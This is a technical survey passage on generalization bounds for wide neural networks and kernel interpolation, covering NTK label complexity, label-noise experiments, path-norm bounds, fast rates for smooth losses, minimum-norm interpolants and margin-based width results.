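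The result of Allen-Zhu and colleagues is broader in other respects. Their network has random bias terms, so it can learn sin and tanh, which are odd, whereas the class of Arora and colleagues contains only linear functions, even functions and their sums. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also allow OPT to be positive. Label noise raises OPT, but the excess over OPT still shrinks with more samples, because the proof needs only about one step per example and doesn't require the network to fit the noisy labels.

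Arora and colleagues object that nobody can verify from the data that a good small target network exists, even after training. One can compute their own measure, yᵀH⁻¹y, from the data by solving one system of n linear equations, without any training.

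## Label complexity measured on image data

Arora and colleagues computed yᵀH⁻¹y for images from MNIST and CIFAR. They used the first two classes of each dataset, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, scaled every image to length 1 and labelled the classes +1 and −1. They trained a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden neurons by gradient descent on the whole training set until the loss converged, with a starting scale κ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. On MNIST this network has 7.84 million trainable weights, or 784 per training image.

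These settings probably lie outside the theorem, which requires κ to be at most λ₀δ/n times an unspecified constant. Since λ₀ is at most 1/2, λ₀δ/n is at most 0.0000025 for 10,000 images and δ = 0.05. The experiments use κ = 0.01, which is at least 4,000 times larger, so they test whether the formula is still informative where the proof may not apply.

### Projections and training speed

Arora and colleagues first projected the labels onto the eigenvectors vᵢ of the Gram matrix. For any labels of ±1, the squared projections (vᵢ·y)² add up to n, here 10,000. For random signs, each squared projection is 1 on average, for any images and any kernel. The nearly flat line they plotted for random labels therefore follows from algebra, and only the result for the true labels could have been different. On both data sets the eigenvalues fell quickly, and the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors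 with the largest eigenvalues.

The network also fitted the true labels faster than the random ones. It was extremely slow on a third, worst-case set, for which Arora and colleagues used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the label vector. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.001, that is 10 steps for λ = 100 and 10,000 steps for λ = 0.1.

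Strong alignment with the top eigenvectors explains fast training, but the test bound can still be large. Suppose n = 10,000 and y has squared length 10,000, with 99% of it along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and 1% along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.01. Training quickly fits almost everything. But the label complexity divides each squared projection by its eigenvalue, so the last 1% alone contributes 100/0.01 = 10,000, which makes the leading term √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) at least 1.4.

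### The bound as labels become random

In the second experiment, Arora and colleagues replaced the labels of a random share p of the training and test images with random signs and trained to convergence again. They compared the leading term with the classification error and average absolute error on the test images. They found that all three rose with p, and they describe the trends as closely matched.

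Replacing a share p of the labels with random signs flips p/2 of them on average, because half of the random signs are wrong. The lower limit on the leading term for flipped labels then becomes about 2√(p(2 − p)). The table compares this limit with the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on test labels randomised in the same way.

| Share of random labels | Lowest possible test error | Floor under the leading term |
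| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.62 |
| 13.4% | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.73 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.00 |

The bound is above 1, and so useless as a guarantee, once about 13% of the labels are random. The true values must be higher than these floors, because the measured eigenvalues are far from equal. With no random labels the floor is close to zero, and whether the bound is below 1 depends on how much of the label vector lies along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues plotted the measure but did not give its numerical values.

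Ranking true labels above random ones is an easy test. Random labels spread evenly over the eigenvectors of every kernel, so any kernel that gives similar images similar predictions should pass it. Predicting which of two kernels will do better on the same true labels is harder, and the norm failed to do so on the MNIST images that Zhang and colleagues preprocessed. Predicting the error rate itself is harder still. In the table, the floor is 56 times the lowest possible error at 1% random labels and 4 times at 100%, so no single rescaling would turn the measure into an error rate.

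### Large and small singular values

Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, found similar alignment in deep networks. They worked with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, which has one row for each output on each training example and one column for each weight. The Gram matrix is the Jacobian times its transpose, so its eigenvalues are the squares of the Jacobian's singular values. They called the directions with singular values above a chosen cut-off the information space, and the rest the nuisance space.

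In their experiments the Jacobian had a few large singular values and many small ones. Most of the true label vector lay in the information space, where training was fast. Label noise fell in the nuisance space, where it slowed training and harmed generalisation. As with random labels, the result for noise follows largely from arithmetic, since pure noise has only a share r/N of its squared length in r out of N directions. The result for true labels depends on the data and the networks.

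The same paper shows how noise raises test error in a small linear problem with 200 examples, 500 features, five strong directions, and noise in both the features and the labels. The label noise has an average squared length of 4, of which 0.1 falls in the five strong directions and 3.9 elsewhere. The test error dropped within a few steps of gradient descent and then slowly rose. In the nuisance space, the expected test error is proportional to 0.04‖w‖² + 4, where w is the weight vector. The 4 comes from noise in the new labels, which training cannot remove. The later rise therefore comes entirely from w getting longer as gradient descent fits noise through weak directions.

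Stopping early avoids most of this growth. In the earlier example, 1% of the labels lay along eigenvalues of 0.01. After 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent has fitted only about 1% of that component. The component then adds about 1 to the squared distance travelled by the weights, instead of 10,000, but leaves a mean squared training error of about 0.01.

Oymak and colleagues accept some bias from labels left unfitted in the nuisance space, and in return their theorem covers networks of constant width if the data are structured enough. Wider networks have a smaller bias. The starting weights need not be random, so the theory also applies to pre-trained networks.

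### How labels align with small eigenvalues

A sharp cut-off says little about how quickly the label projections shrink among the small eigenvalues, which is what decides the size of yᵀH⁻¹y. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured this. They used a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They also used a convolutional network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet-10. Leaving out the top few eigenvalues, they found on every data set that

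(vᵢ·y)² is roughly proportional to λᵢ².

The relation held throughout training, even though a finite network's kernel changes. For the residual (the network's output minus the labels), the squared projection was proportional to λᵢ instead of λᵢ².

Their explanation starts from two inputs separated by a small angle θ. The smaller eigenvalue of the inputs' Gram matrix is of order θ, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. If the labels differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, the squared projection of the labels onto this eigenvector, (y₁ − y₂)²/2, is at most of order θ², the same order as the squared eigenvalue. For the ReLU kernel at 10 degrees, opposite labels gave a label complexity of about 57. If the labels differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, this eigenvector contributes at most 0.43 to the label complexity.

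The argument gives only an upper limit on the projection. Two neighbouring images of the same class have equal labels, so the projection of their labels onto (1, −1) is zero, well below λ². Marreddy and Liu's theorem for larger data sets covers only one eigenvector, which belongs to one close pair. This explains why projections onto eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are small, but the evidence for an exponent of 2 across the spectrum comes mainly from the measurements.

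The paper derives a test bound from this proportionality. If (vᵢ·y)² = cλᵢ² for every i, then yᵀH⁻¹y = c Σ λᵢ = c·tr(H). The paper states the bound as order tr(H)/n, but its proof gives √(2c·tr(H)/n). For inputs of length 1 and the ReLU kernel, tr(H)/n is always 1/2, so the bound equals √c and shrinks with more data only if c does.

There is reason to expect c to shrink as n grows. The squared projections add up to n, so if the law held for the whole spectrum, c would be n/Σ λᵢ². The sum Σ λᵢ² equals the sum of the squared entries of H, which grows like n². If a typical pair of images is 60 degrees apart, a typical entry is 1/6, and for 10,000 images √c would be about 0.06. But the law leaves out the top few eigenvalues, which make up most of Σ λᵢ², so the actual c could be much larger. Marreddy and Liu did not evaluate the test bound on data. They computed the spectra on batches of 100 images,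 averaged over 500 batches, to avoid numerical errors in small eigenvalues. Their measurements therefore don't cover the far smaller eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of 10,000 images.

The law for the residual leads to a much worse bound. The residual is the labels minus the network's starting outputs, and gradient descent has to fit it. If its squared projections are cλᵢ for every i, each eigenvector adds the same amount c to the label complexity, and the leading term is twice the root-mean-square residual. For labels of ±1 and starting outputs unrelated to them, this is at least about 2, the same minimum as for random labels. Having to undo the network's random starting function therefore adds a lot to the label complexity, which is one reason why the theorem of Arora and colleagues requires tiny starting weights.

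The residual law does better at predicting training speed. It implies that the training loss after t steps is proportional to Σ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ. Marreddy and Liu trained on 1,000 images for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The new formula followed the loss closely as it fell, while the older bound, based on the smallest eigenvalue, stayed almost flat. The smallest eigenvalue no longer appears in the rate, but it still appears in the width condition. For five hidden layers, the theorem requires a width that grows like λ_min⁻³⁴.

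### A bound that follows the training path

All these measures use a fixed kernel, but practical networks change theirs during training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, use the loss path kernel instead. For two labelled examples, it takes the inner product of their loss gradients and adds this up along the whole training path. For gradient descent with infinitely small steps up to time T, the main term of the bound on the gap between test and training loss is

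Γ = (2/n) · √(L(0) − L(T)) · √(Σᵢ ∫ ‖∇ℓᵢ(t)‖² dt),

where L(t) is the training loss at time t and ∇ℓᵢ(t) is the gradient of the loss on example i. Γ is small if the gradients of individual examples die out quickly. For a fixed ReLU kernel, squared error and labels of ±1, Γ is at most √(yᵀH⁻¹y/(2n)), which is half the leading term of Arora and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Γ rose and then levelled off close to the measured generalisation gap. A norm-based bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) was 12,557.3 for the same network. When Chen and colleagues replaced some labels with random ones, Γ and the gap rose together. Γ also followed the gap for the deep convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, trained on all of CIFAR-10.

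Γ is only part of the bound. The bound also includes 3√(ln(4n/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.12 for 4,000 images and δ = 0.05, and a term of order √(T/n), which is about 0.14 here before an unspecified constant. The theorem also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but the experiment used the logistic loss, which can be far above 1 on a confidently misclassified image. Computing Γ requires the gradient norm of every example at every step, or 32 million norms in the cat and dog experiment, whereas label complexity requires no training.

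### Path-norm bounds below 1

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained a complete bound below 1, with every constant included. Their measure is the path-norm of the distance from initialisation,

Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ(0)‖,

where wⱼ is the weight vector of neuron j, wⱼ(0) its starting value and vⱼ its output weight. If all output weights are ±1/√m, as in the network of Arora and colleagues, the path-norm is at most the total distance that the weights travel. The two are equal if every neuron moves equally far, and if only one neuron moves, the path-norm is smaller by a factor of √m.

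Lei and Xie's bound on the gap between test and training loss is roughly the path-norm divided by √n, plus a term for the random starting network and a term for the failure probability. The path-norm term depends on the width m through a logarithm. As m increases from 64 to 262,144 neurons, the factor containing it grows from about 7.8 to 11.5, while √m grows 64-fold. Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of their class, which matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

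The experiments tested the bound on 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, at widths from 64 to 262,144, and on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, at widths up to 131,072. Each experiment used five random seeds. The bound was below 1 in every setting and hardly changed with width, while none of the older bounds computed stayed below 1 throughout. The widest MNIST network had about 268 million first-layer weights, more than 20,000 per training image.

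A value below 1 is still a weak guarantee. It limits only the gap between training and test loss, so a bound on the test loss must also include the training loss. Lei and Xie stopped training once the training error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data. On MNIST that limit was 20 passes, or about 1,000 steps, which leaves the weights little time to move. Telling a 1 from a 7 is also easy, so a useful bound would have to be close to a very small error rate. All the runs used true labels, so they don't show how the path-norm responds to label noise.

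## Noise-free regression and minimum-norm solutions

The bounds of Arora and colleagues, and the later ones measured on image data, shrink no faster than 1/√n. They rest on a Rademacher theorem that allows the loss to change as fast as the prediction, even when the prediction is nearly correct. Squared error is almost flat near a correct prediction, so small changes to a good predictor hardly affect it. If the labels are exact, this flatness gives the minimum-norm interpolant a squared error of order 1/n, and the error falls even faster for smoother targets.

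### Small losses have small slopes

*Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) worked out this effect for any smooth loss. A loss is smooth if its slope changes by at most a constant q when the prediction changes by one unit. For the squared error (f(x) − y)², q is 2. Absolute error is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at the label.

Suppose that at some prediction the loss has value ℓ and slope g. Moving the prediction downhill by g/q lowers the loss by at least g²/(2q), because the slope cannot reach zero any sooner. The loss is never negative, so

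g² ≤ 2qℓ.

For squared error and a prediction that is off by e, both sides equal 4e².

The standard theorem bounds the expected loss L of a function that fits the training data exactly by about 2D · R(F), where D is the steepest slope of the loss and R(F) the Rademacher complexity of the class. If we replace D by the typical slope √(2qL), we get L ≤ 2R(F)√(2qL), and solving for L gives

L ≤ 8q · R(F)².

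The complexity now enters squared, which turns 1/√n into 1/n.

This shortcut is not a proof, because the class also contains bad functions, for which the slope is large. Srebro and colleagues therefore consider only functions whose training loss is at most r, and prove that the losses of these functions have a Rademacher complexity of at most 21√(6qr) · log^1.5(64n) · R(F), which shrinks as r does. Setting this bound equal to r and solving for r gives a bound on the expected loss of order q log³(n) R(F)².

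If even the best function in the class has a positive expected loss L*, the function with the smallest training loss has an expected loss of at most

L* + qR(F)² + √(qL*) · R(F),

up to constants and logarithms. Write M for the squared norm that the class allows, so that R(F)² is about M/n. With all constants set to 1, the fast term M/n is larger than the slow term √(ML*/n) until n reaches M/L*. For M = 4 and L* = 0.01 that happens at 400 examples. The slow term is unavoidable for classes defined by a norm, even though squared error is strongly convex. With exact labels L* is zero and the slow term disappears.

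### The squared error of the minimum-norm interpolant

Let the labels be yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) for a target f* of finite kernel norm. The minimum-norm interpolant has zero training loss, and its norm is at most ‖f*‖. It therefore belongs to the class of functions of norm at most ‖f*‖, which doesn't depend on the sample. For the ReLU kernel, R(F)² is at most ‖f*‖²/(2n), and all labels and predictions lie between −‖f*‖/√2 and ‖f*‖/√2. The theorem then bounds the expected squared error, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

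K‖f*‖² (log³ n + 2 log(1/δ)) / n.

Srebro and colleagues show only that K is below 100,000. With K at that limit, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7,900‖f*‖², so the theorem gives the right exponent but is too loose to be useful numerically. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) removes the hidden constant and the logarithms for linear regression with Gaussian data.

A more direct argument gives a small constant using only the label complexity yᵀH⁻¹y. When one example is added to a sample of k, let r be the error that the old minimum-norm interpolant makes on it. The old and new weight vectors both fit the first k examples, so their difference is perpendicular to the old vector, and by Pythagoras the label complexity rises by the squared length of that difference. The difference changes the output on the new input by r, and the feature vector of that input has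 squared length 1/2, so the label complexity rises by at least 2r².

The label complexity starts at zero and never exceeds ‖f*‖², so the squared errors on all new examples together add up to at most ‖f*‖²/2. Each new example is a fresh random draw, so the squared error on it is, on average, the expected squared error of the current interpolant. Averaged over the sample sizes from 0 to n − 1, that expected squared error is at most

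‖f*‖²/(2n).

In the earlier example of two inputs 60 degrees apart, the target has a squared norm of 2 and the labels are 1/3 at x₂ and 1 at x₁. The interpolant fitted to x₂ alone predicts 1/9 at x₁, an error of 8/9. Adding x₁ to the data raises the label complexity from 2/9 to 2. This increase of 1.78 exceeds the required minimum of 2 · (8/9)² = 1.58.

The bound is an average over sample sizes, so the error at a particular size could be larger. But the expected squared error can exceed a level ε at no more than ‖f*‖²/(2ε) sample sizes. For a linear target with squared norm 4, it exceeds 0.01 at no more than 200 sample sizes. Srebro and colleagues prove a similar bound without logarithms for gradient descent that passes through the data once and averages its weights.

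### What the fast rate adds

A bound of ‖f*‖²/(2n) on the squared error implies a mean absolute error of at most ‖f*‖/√(2n). The leading term of Arora and colleagues' bound for the same target is ‖f*‖√(2/n), which is twice as large. For the linear target, the first bound reaches a mean absolute error of 0.1 with 200 examples, while the leading term of Arora and colleagues' bound needs 800. Both fall like 1/√n, so the fast rate in squared error improves only the constant in absolute error.

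An example by Srebro and colleagues shows that the exponent for absolute error cannot improve in general. The input is one of 2n perpendicular unit vectors, chosen at random, and each has a fixed label of 1/√n or −1/√n with an unpredictable sign. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the signs unknown, and on those inputs any method has a mean absolute error of at least 1/√n and a mean squared error of at least 1/n. Averaged over all inputs, these errors are at least 1/(2√n) and 1/(2n), although the labels have no noise and the target's squared norm is only 2.

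The fast rate limits rare large errors. A predictor with a mean absolute error of 0.01 can be off by 1 on 1% of inputs, but one with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 can be off by 1 on at most 0.01% of them. In classification with labels of ±1, the gain is larger because the 1/n bound also applies to the misclassification rate.

### Smoother targets

In the example with 2n perpendicular inputs, the problem changes with the sample size. For one fixed kernel, the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … shrink, and this makes learning faster. Long, Peng and Wu (2024), in *A Duality Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression in the Noiseless Regime*, proved how much faster under two assumptions. The capacity condition is that λⱼ falls like j⁻ᵗ for some t > 1. The source condition is that the target Σ cⱼψⱼ, written in the kernel's eigenfunctions ψⱼ, has a finite value of

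‖f*‖²ₛ = Σ cⱼ²/λⱼˢ.

At s = 1 this is the squared kernel norm, and a larger s demands a smoother target. With exact labels, the squared error is then of order

n^(−t · min(s, 2)),

up to logarithms, for any s above 1/t. When s is at least 1, the result covers the minimum-norm interpolant. For rougher targets the theorem needs a small penalty on the norm, as in kernel ridge regression, but in the experiments interpolation did about equally well.

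The exponent follows from how much of the target n examples can determine, which is roughly its components along the first n eigenfunctions. The components with eigenvalues below a cut-off ρ have a total squared size of at most ρˢ‖f*‖²ₛ, and for n examples the cut-off is about λₙ, or n⁻ᵗ.

No method can do better in the worst case when s is at most 2. Some nonzero combination f of the first n + 1 eigenfunctions is zero at all n inputs, because n homogeneous linear equations in n + 1 coefficients always have a nonzero solution. The labels are then all zero, so no method can tell f from −f. If ‖f‖ₛ = 1, the mean square of f is at least λₙ₊₁ˢ, which is the lower bound that Long and colleagues prove.

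Their theorem also gives a usable constant at s = 1 without any assumption on the eigenvalues. For the ReLU kernel, the squared error is at most 16ρ‖f*‖² with probability 1 − δ if n ≥ 5F log(14F/δ), where F = 1/(2ρ). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the smallest ρ that meets this condition gives a bound of about 0.043‖f*‖².

The rate n^(−ts) also requires that no region of the input space dominate the eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. This holds when the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded, or when the kernel depends only on x·x′ and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. In other cases, sampling some regions more heavily and weighting the examples to compensate can restore the rate. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, the error does too, up to logarithms in the exponent.

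### A worked exponent

Long and colleagues tested the rates with the kernel min(x, x′) on the interval from 0 to 1. Its eigenvalues are ((2j − 1)π/2)⁻², so t = 2. They used up to 1,001 inputs, averaged the results over 100 samples, and found exponents close to the predicted ones.

| Target | Smoothness s up to | Error with exact labels | Best rate with noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Σ λⱼ^(5/8) ψⱼ | 3/4 | n^(−1.5) | n^(−0.60) |
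| Σ λⱼ^(3/4) ψⱼ | 1 | n^(−2) | n^(−0.67) |
| sin(2πx) | 3/2 | n^(−3) | n^(−0.75) |
| sin(3πx/2) | no limit | n^(−4) | n^(−0.80) |

The last column gives the exponent that kernel ridge regression achieves with noisy labels, which is st/(st + 1) for s up to 2. It stays below 1 for every target, while all four exponents for exact labels are above 1.

We can check the exponents for this kernel by hand. The squared norm of f is the integral of f′(x)² for functions with f(0) = 0, so the minimum-norm interpolant starts at the origin, joins the data points by straight lines and stays flat after the last point. Between two points a distance h apart, a straight line differs from a smooth curve by order h². The typical gap is 1/n, so the squared error is of order n⁻⁴. For sin(3πx/2) the constant is about 247, so 100 examples give a mean squared error of about 0.0000025.

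The error falls more slowly for sin(2πx) because its slope is 2π at x = 1, the right-hand end of the interval, while the interpolant is flat there. Between the last sample point and x = 1, the error grows in proportion to the distance from that point, which adds a squared error of about 8π²/n³, or 0.00008 for 100 examples. Although sin(2πx) is infinitely differentiable, it lacks the zero slope at x = 1 that every eigenfunction of this kernel has. If the sample always included x = 1, the error would fall like n⁻⁴ for this target too.

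*General superconvergence for kernel-based approximation* (Karvonen, Santin and Wenzel, 2025) shows that such boundary conditions are common. Two kernels can have the same function space, with equivalent norms, and still require the target to behave differently at the boundary to reach the faster rates. The number of derivatives a target has is therefore not enough to predict its exponent.

### The limit at s = 2

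Smoothness beyond s = 2 does not help. In the worked example, straight lines cannot use anything beyond the second derivative. Wenzel (2026) proved in *Sharp inverse statements for kernel approximation* that this limit comes from the kernel functions, not from how a method combines them. The result covers kernels whose function space is a Sobolev space, which contains the functions with τ square-integrable derivatives. The fill distance h of a sample is the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest data point. If, for every evenly spread sequence of samples, some combination of the kernel functions at the data points approximates a target with a root-mean-square error that falls faster than h^(2τ), then the target is zero.

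Wenzel also proved the converse of the usual theorems, that an observed rate below the limit determines the target's smoothness s, so the rate and s determine each other.

The fill distance is of little use in high dimensions, where no realistic sample comes close to every possible input. Lin, Chang and Sun (2020), in *Kernel Interpolation of High Dimensional Scattered Data*, replaced it with the difference between the kernel's integral operator and its version on the sample. In their experiment with 500 random points in the unit cube, the condition number of a Gaussian kernel matrix (the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue) fell towards 1 as the dimension rose from 2 to 100. Interpolation is then numerically stable, but the value at one point has little effect on predictions at the others.

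High dimension also weakens the gain from eigenvalue decay. For the ReLU kernel with bias terms and inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, t is d/(d − 1). This is 1.5 in three dimensions and about 1.001 in 784, the dimension of MNIST images. In 784 dimensions, a target that only has finite norm is therefore learned at almost the rate 1/n.

A smoother target gives a better bound, but only for large samples. Without bias terms, a linear target β·x with ‖β‖ = 1 lies along eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1/(4d), so its squared norm is 4 at s = 1 and 16d at s = 2. The corresponding versions of Long and colleagues' bound are 64ρ and 256dρ², and the second is smaller only when the cut-off ρ is below 1/(4d). With their constants and d = 784, this takes about 100,000 examples.

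### Minimum-norm solutions in other models

The minimum-norm solution depends on the choice of norm. *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2021) compares three models with exact labels, each with its own norm.

A random-feature model draws its neurons at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights aⱼ. Its natural norm is the root mean square of these weights, and for very wide models this becomes a kernel norm. In a two-layer ReLU network, training also changes the neurons. The corresponding norm is the path-norm, here measured from zero:

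(1/m) Σⱼ |aⱼ| (‖bⱼ‖₁ + |cⱼ|),

where bⱼ are the incoming weights of neuron j, ‖bⱼ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and cⱼ is the bias.

For infinitely wide networks the path-norm becomes the Barron norm. The target is written as an average of a(w) · max(0, w·(x, 1)) over neurons w drawn from some distribution, where the absolute weights of each neuron add up to 1. The Barron norm is the smallest possible average of |a(w)| over all such distributions. The kernel norm for a given distribution is the smallest possible root mean square of a(w) when that distribution is fixed. The average of |a(w)| is never larger than the root mean square, so the Barron norm is at most the kernel norm for any distribution, and the functions of finite Barron norm are the union of all these kernel spaces. A single neuron has a Barron norm of at most 1, because the distribution can put all its probability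 on that neuron, whereas a kernel has to build the same function out of many other neurons.

Residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input, have a norm of the same type. It is the sum, over all paths through the layers, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. Its limit for infinite depth is the flow-induced norm.

| Model | Norm of the target | Size required |
| --- | --- | --- |
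| Random features | kernel norm | width 8n² ln(2n²/δ)/λ² |
| Two-layer ReLU network | Barron norm | width 8n² ln(2n²)/λ² |
| Residual network | flow-induced norm | depth of order n² ln(2n)/λ² or more |

In the table, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the model's kernel matrix on the sample. The required depth of the residual network also grows with high powers of the target's norm and the layer width. For 1,000 examples, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the random-feature model needs about 1.4 trillion neurons.

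The proof for the two-layer network builds an exact fit by adding two networks. The first has at least 6n/λ neurons and approximates the target on the training inputs, with a path-norm of at most twice the target's Barron norm. The second fits the remaining errors exactly, and because these are small, its path-norm is at most the Barron norm. The combined network fits every label with a path-norm of at most three times the Barron norm, so the same bound holds for the exact fit with the smallest path-norm.

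For all three models, the mean squared error is at most of order (norm² + 1)/√n, with an extra factor √ln(2d) for the two networks. E and colleagues get this slow 1/√n rate because they treat squared error as a loss whose slope can be as large as the predictions. The smooth-loss theorem needs only the Rademacher complexity, which is at most 2C√(2 ln(2d)/n) for two-layer networks with path-norm at most C. These networks therefore reach a squared error of order ‖f*‖² ln(2d)/n, up to logarithms in n, where ‖f*‖ is the Barron norm.

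### Which of these solutions gradient descent finds

A random-feature model is linear in its output weights, so gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The same is true of a wide network near initialisation, but its kernel comes from gradients instead of neuron outputs.

The path-norm adds absolute values instead of squares, which leads to a different solution. With one training input of label 1 and two neurons of equal size that output 1 and 2 on it, every gradient step from zero changes the output weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so training ends at (0.2, 0.4). The absolute values of these weights add up to 0.6. The weights (0, 0.5) also fit the label and add up to 0.5, but their sum of squares is 0.25 instead of 0.2. Minimising the path-norm therefore concentrates the fit on the most useful neurons instead of spreading it over all of them, as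 gradient descent does.

A two-layer network can lower its path-norm further by turning its neurons towards useful directions, which training near initialisation prevents. Outside that regime, gradient descent may find solutions of small path-norm in some problems, but the theorems of E and colleagues assume the minimum-norm solution and do not provide an algorithm that reaches it.

### Estimating the target's norm from samples

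All these bounds depend on the norm of the target, which is unknown in practice. The label complexity gives only a lower limit on this norm, and no finite sample can give an upper limit without further assumptions. For example, with the kernel min(x, x′), adding a spike of height 0.1 and half-width 0.0001 between two data points changes none of the labels. The spike adds 200 to the squared norm, about ten times the squared norm of sin(2πx), but changes the function by less than 0.000001 in mean square.

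If the target is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the label complexity approaches ‖f*‖² at a predictable rate, so one can extrapolate to the limit. For sin(2πx) on evenly spaced points that include x = 1, the label complexity is 16 with 4 points, 18.75 with 8 and 19.49 with 16. The second increase is smaller than the first by a factor of 3.7. If later increases keep shrinking by that factor, the limit is 19.76, close to the true squared norm of 2π² ≈ 19.74.

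*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives two algorithms based on this idea. One fits the curve c − c′hᵝ to the label complexity at several fill distances h and returns √c as the norm estimate. The other fits the changes between successive interpolants and sums them as a geometric series, which is meant to give an upper bound on the norm. Tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. For sin(2πx) and one of the smoother kernels, the estimates were 21.190 and 21.288, compared with a true norm of 21.192.

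Wenzel and colleagues describe the second estimate as always above the true norm, but their results include a small exception, also for sin(2πx), where a rougher kernel gave 4.49873 against a true norm of 4.49880. The theory behind the rates is exact, but the extrapolation from a finite sample is a heuristic. In a test on the controller of a simulated chemical reactor, the estimated norm was 46.0, and the error bounds computed from it for an interpolant of 50 points held on a grid of 10,000 points.

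The method needs exact labels, a kernel of finite smoothness and a dense grid of inputs, which restricts it to a few dimensions. A dense grid is impossible for images with 784 pixels, but one can still compute the label complexity on growing subsets of the data. If the complexity levels off, the labels are consistent with a target of finite norm. If it keeps growing in proportion to the subset size n, the labels are noisy or the target lies outside the kernel's space.

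## Two classes separated by a margin, in shallow and deep networks

Regression requires a function that reproduces every label. In classification with labels +1 and −1, the output only needs the right sign, so for a point labelled +1 an output of 3 is as good as an output of 1. Bounds for classification can therefore assume only that a function of small norm separates the two classes by a margin, which is weaker than requiring it to fit every label exactly.

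### The kernel margin

A function f of kernel norm 1 separates the training examples with margin γ₁ if yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ γ₁ for every i. The kernel margin is the largest γ₁ that any function of norm 1 achieves. Dividing the best function by its margin gives a function of norm 1/γ₁ with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1, so

1/γ₁² = the minimum of zᵀH⁻¹z over all vectors z with yᵢzᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The label vector y is one of these vectors z, so 1/γ₁² is at most the label complexity yᵀH⁻¹y. The two are equal for two inputs 60 degrees apart, where opposite labels give a label complexity of 6 and a margin of 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, and equal labels give a label complexity of 3 and a margin of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. On larger samples 1/γ₁² can be much smaller, because a function that outputs 3 on an easy example does not need extra norm to bring that output down to 1.

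*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) uses a slightly stricter margin. A function in the space of the ReLU kernel is given by a displacement v(w) for every possible starting weight vector w. Its output at x is the average of v(w)·x over random w, with w that are inactive on x contributing zero. The kernel norm limits the root-mean-square length of v, but the paper requires v(w) to have length at most 1 for every w, so that no neuron has to move much more than the others. The resulting margin γ lies between γ₁² and γ₁. It cannot exceed 1/2, because a random neuron is active on a given input half the time.

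Linearly separable data give a simple example. Suppose a unit vector u satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ₀ for every example. Setting v(w) = u for all w gives the output u·x/2, so γ is at least half the linear margin γ₀.

Random labels shrink the margin. Ji and Telgarsky state that with probability 0.9 it is at most 1/√(20n). The order 1/√n is right, but the constant is too small, because for n perpendicular inputs the Gram matrix is half the identity and the margin is exactly 1/√(2n) for any labels. A larger constant works for any inputs. The smallest of the values yᵢf(xᵢ) is at most their average, and for a function of norm 1 this average is at most the length of (1/n) Σ yᵢφ(xᵢ). With random labels, the expected squared length is 1/(2n), so by Markov's inequality the margin is at most √(5/n) with probability at least 0.9. For 10,000 randomly labelled images, this upper limit is 0.022. When the margin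 γ is this small, a bound of order 1/(γ²n) stays above a positive constant however large the sample.

### A width that depends on n only through logarithms

The logistic loss of an output f(x) is ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). It is 0.69 when the output is zero and close to e^(−y·f(x)) when y·f(x) is large and positive. No finite output makes the loss zero, but the loss falls exponentially, so a moderate change in the weights is enough to make it small. Moving the weights a distance D in the separating direction raises every y·f(x) by about γD, and the loss drops to about e^(−γD). For γ = 0.1, a loss of 0.1 requires a distance of 23, and a loss of 0.0001 requires 92.

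Ji and Telgarsky's theorem concerns the two-layer ReLU network of the earlier sections, with standard Gaussian starting weights and fixed output signs. Let

D = (4/γ) · (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)).

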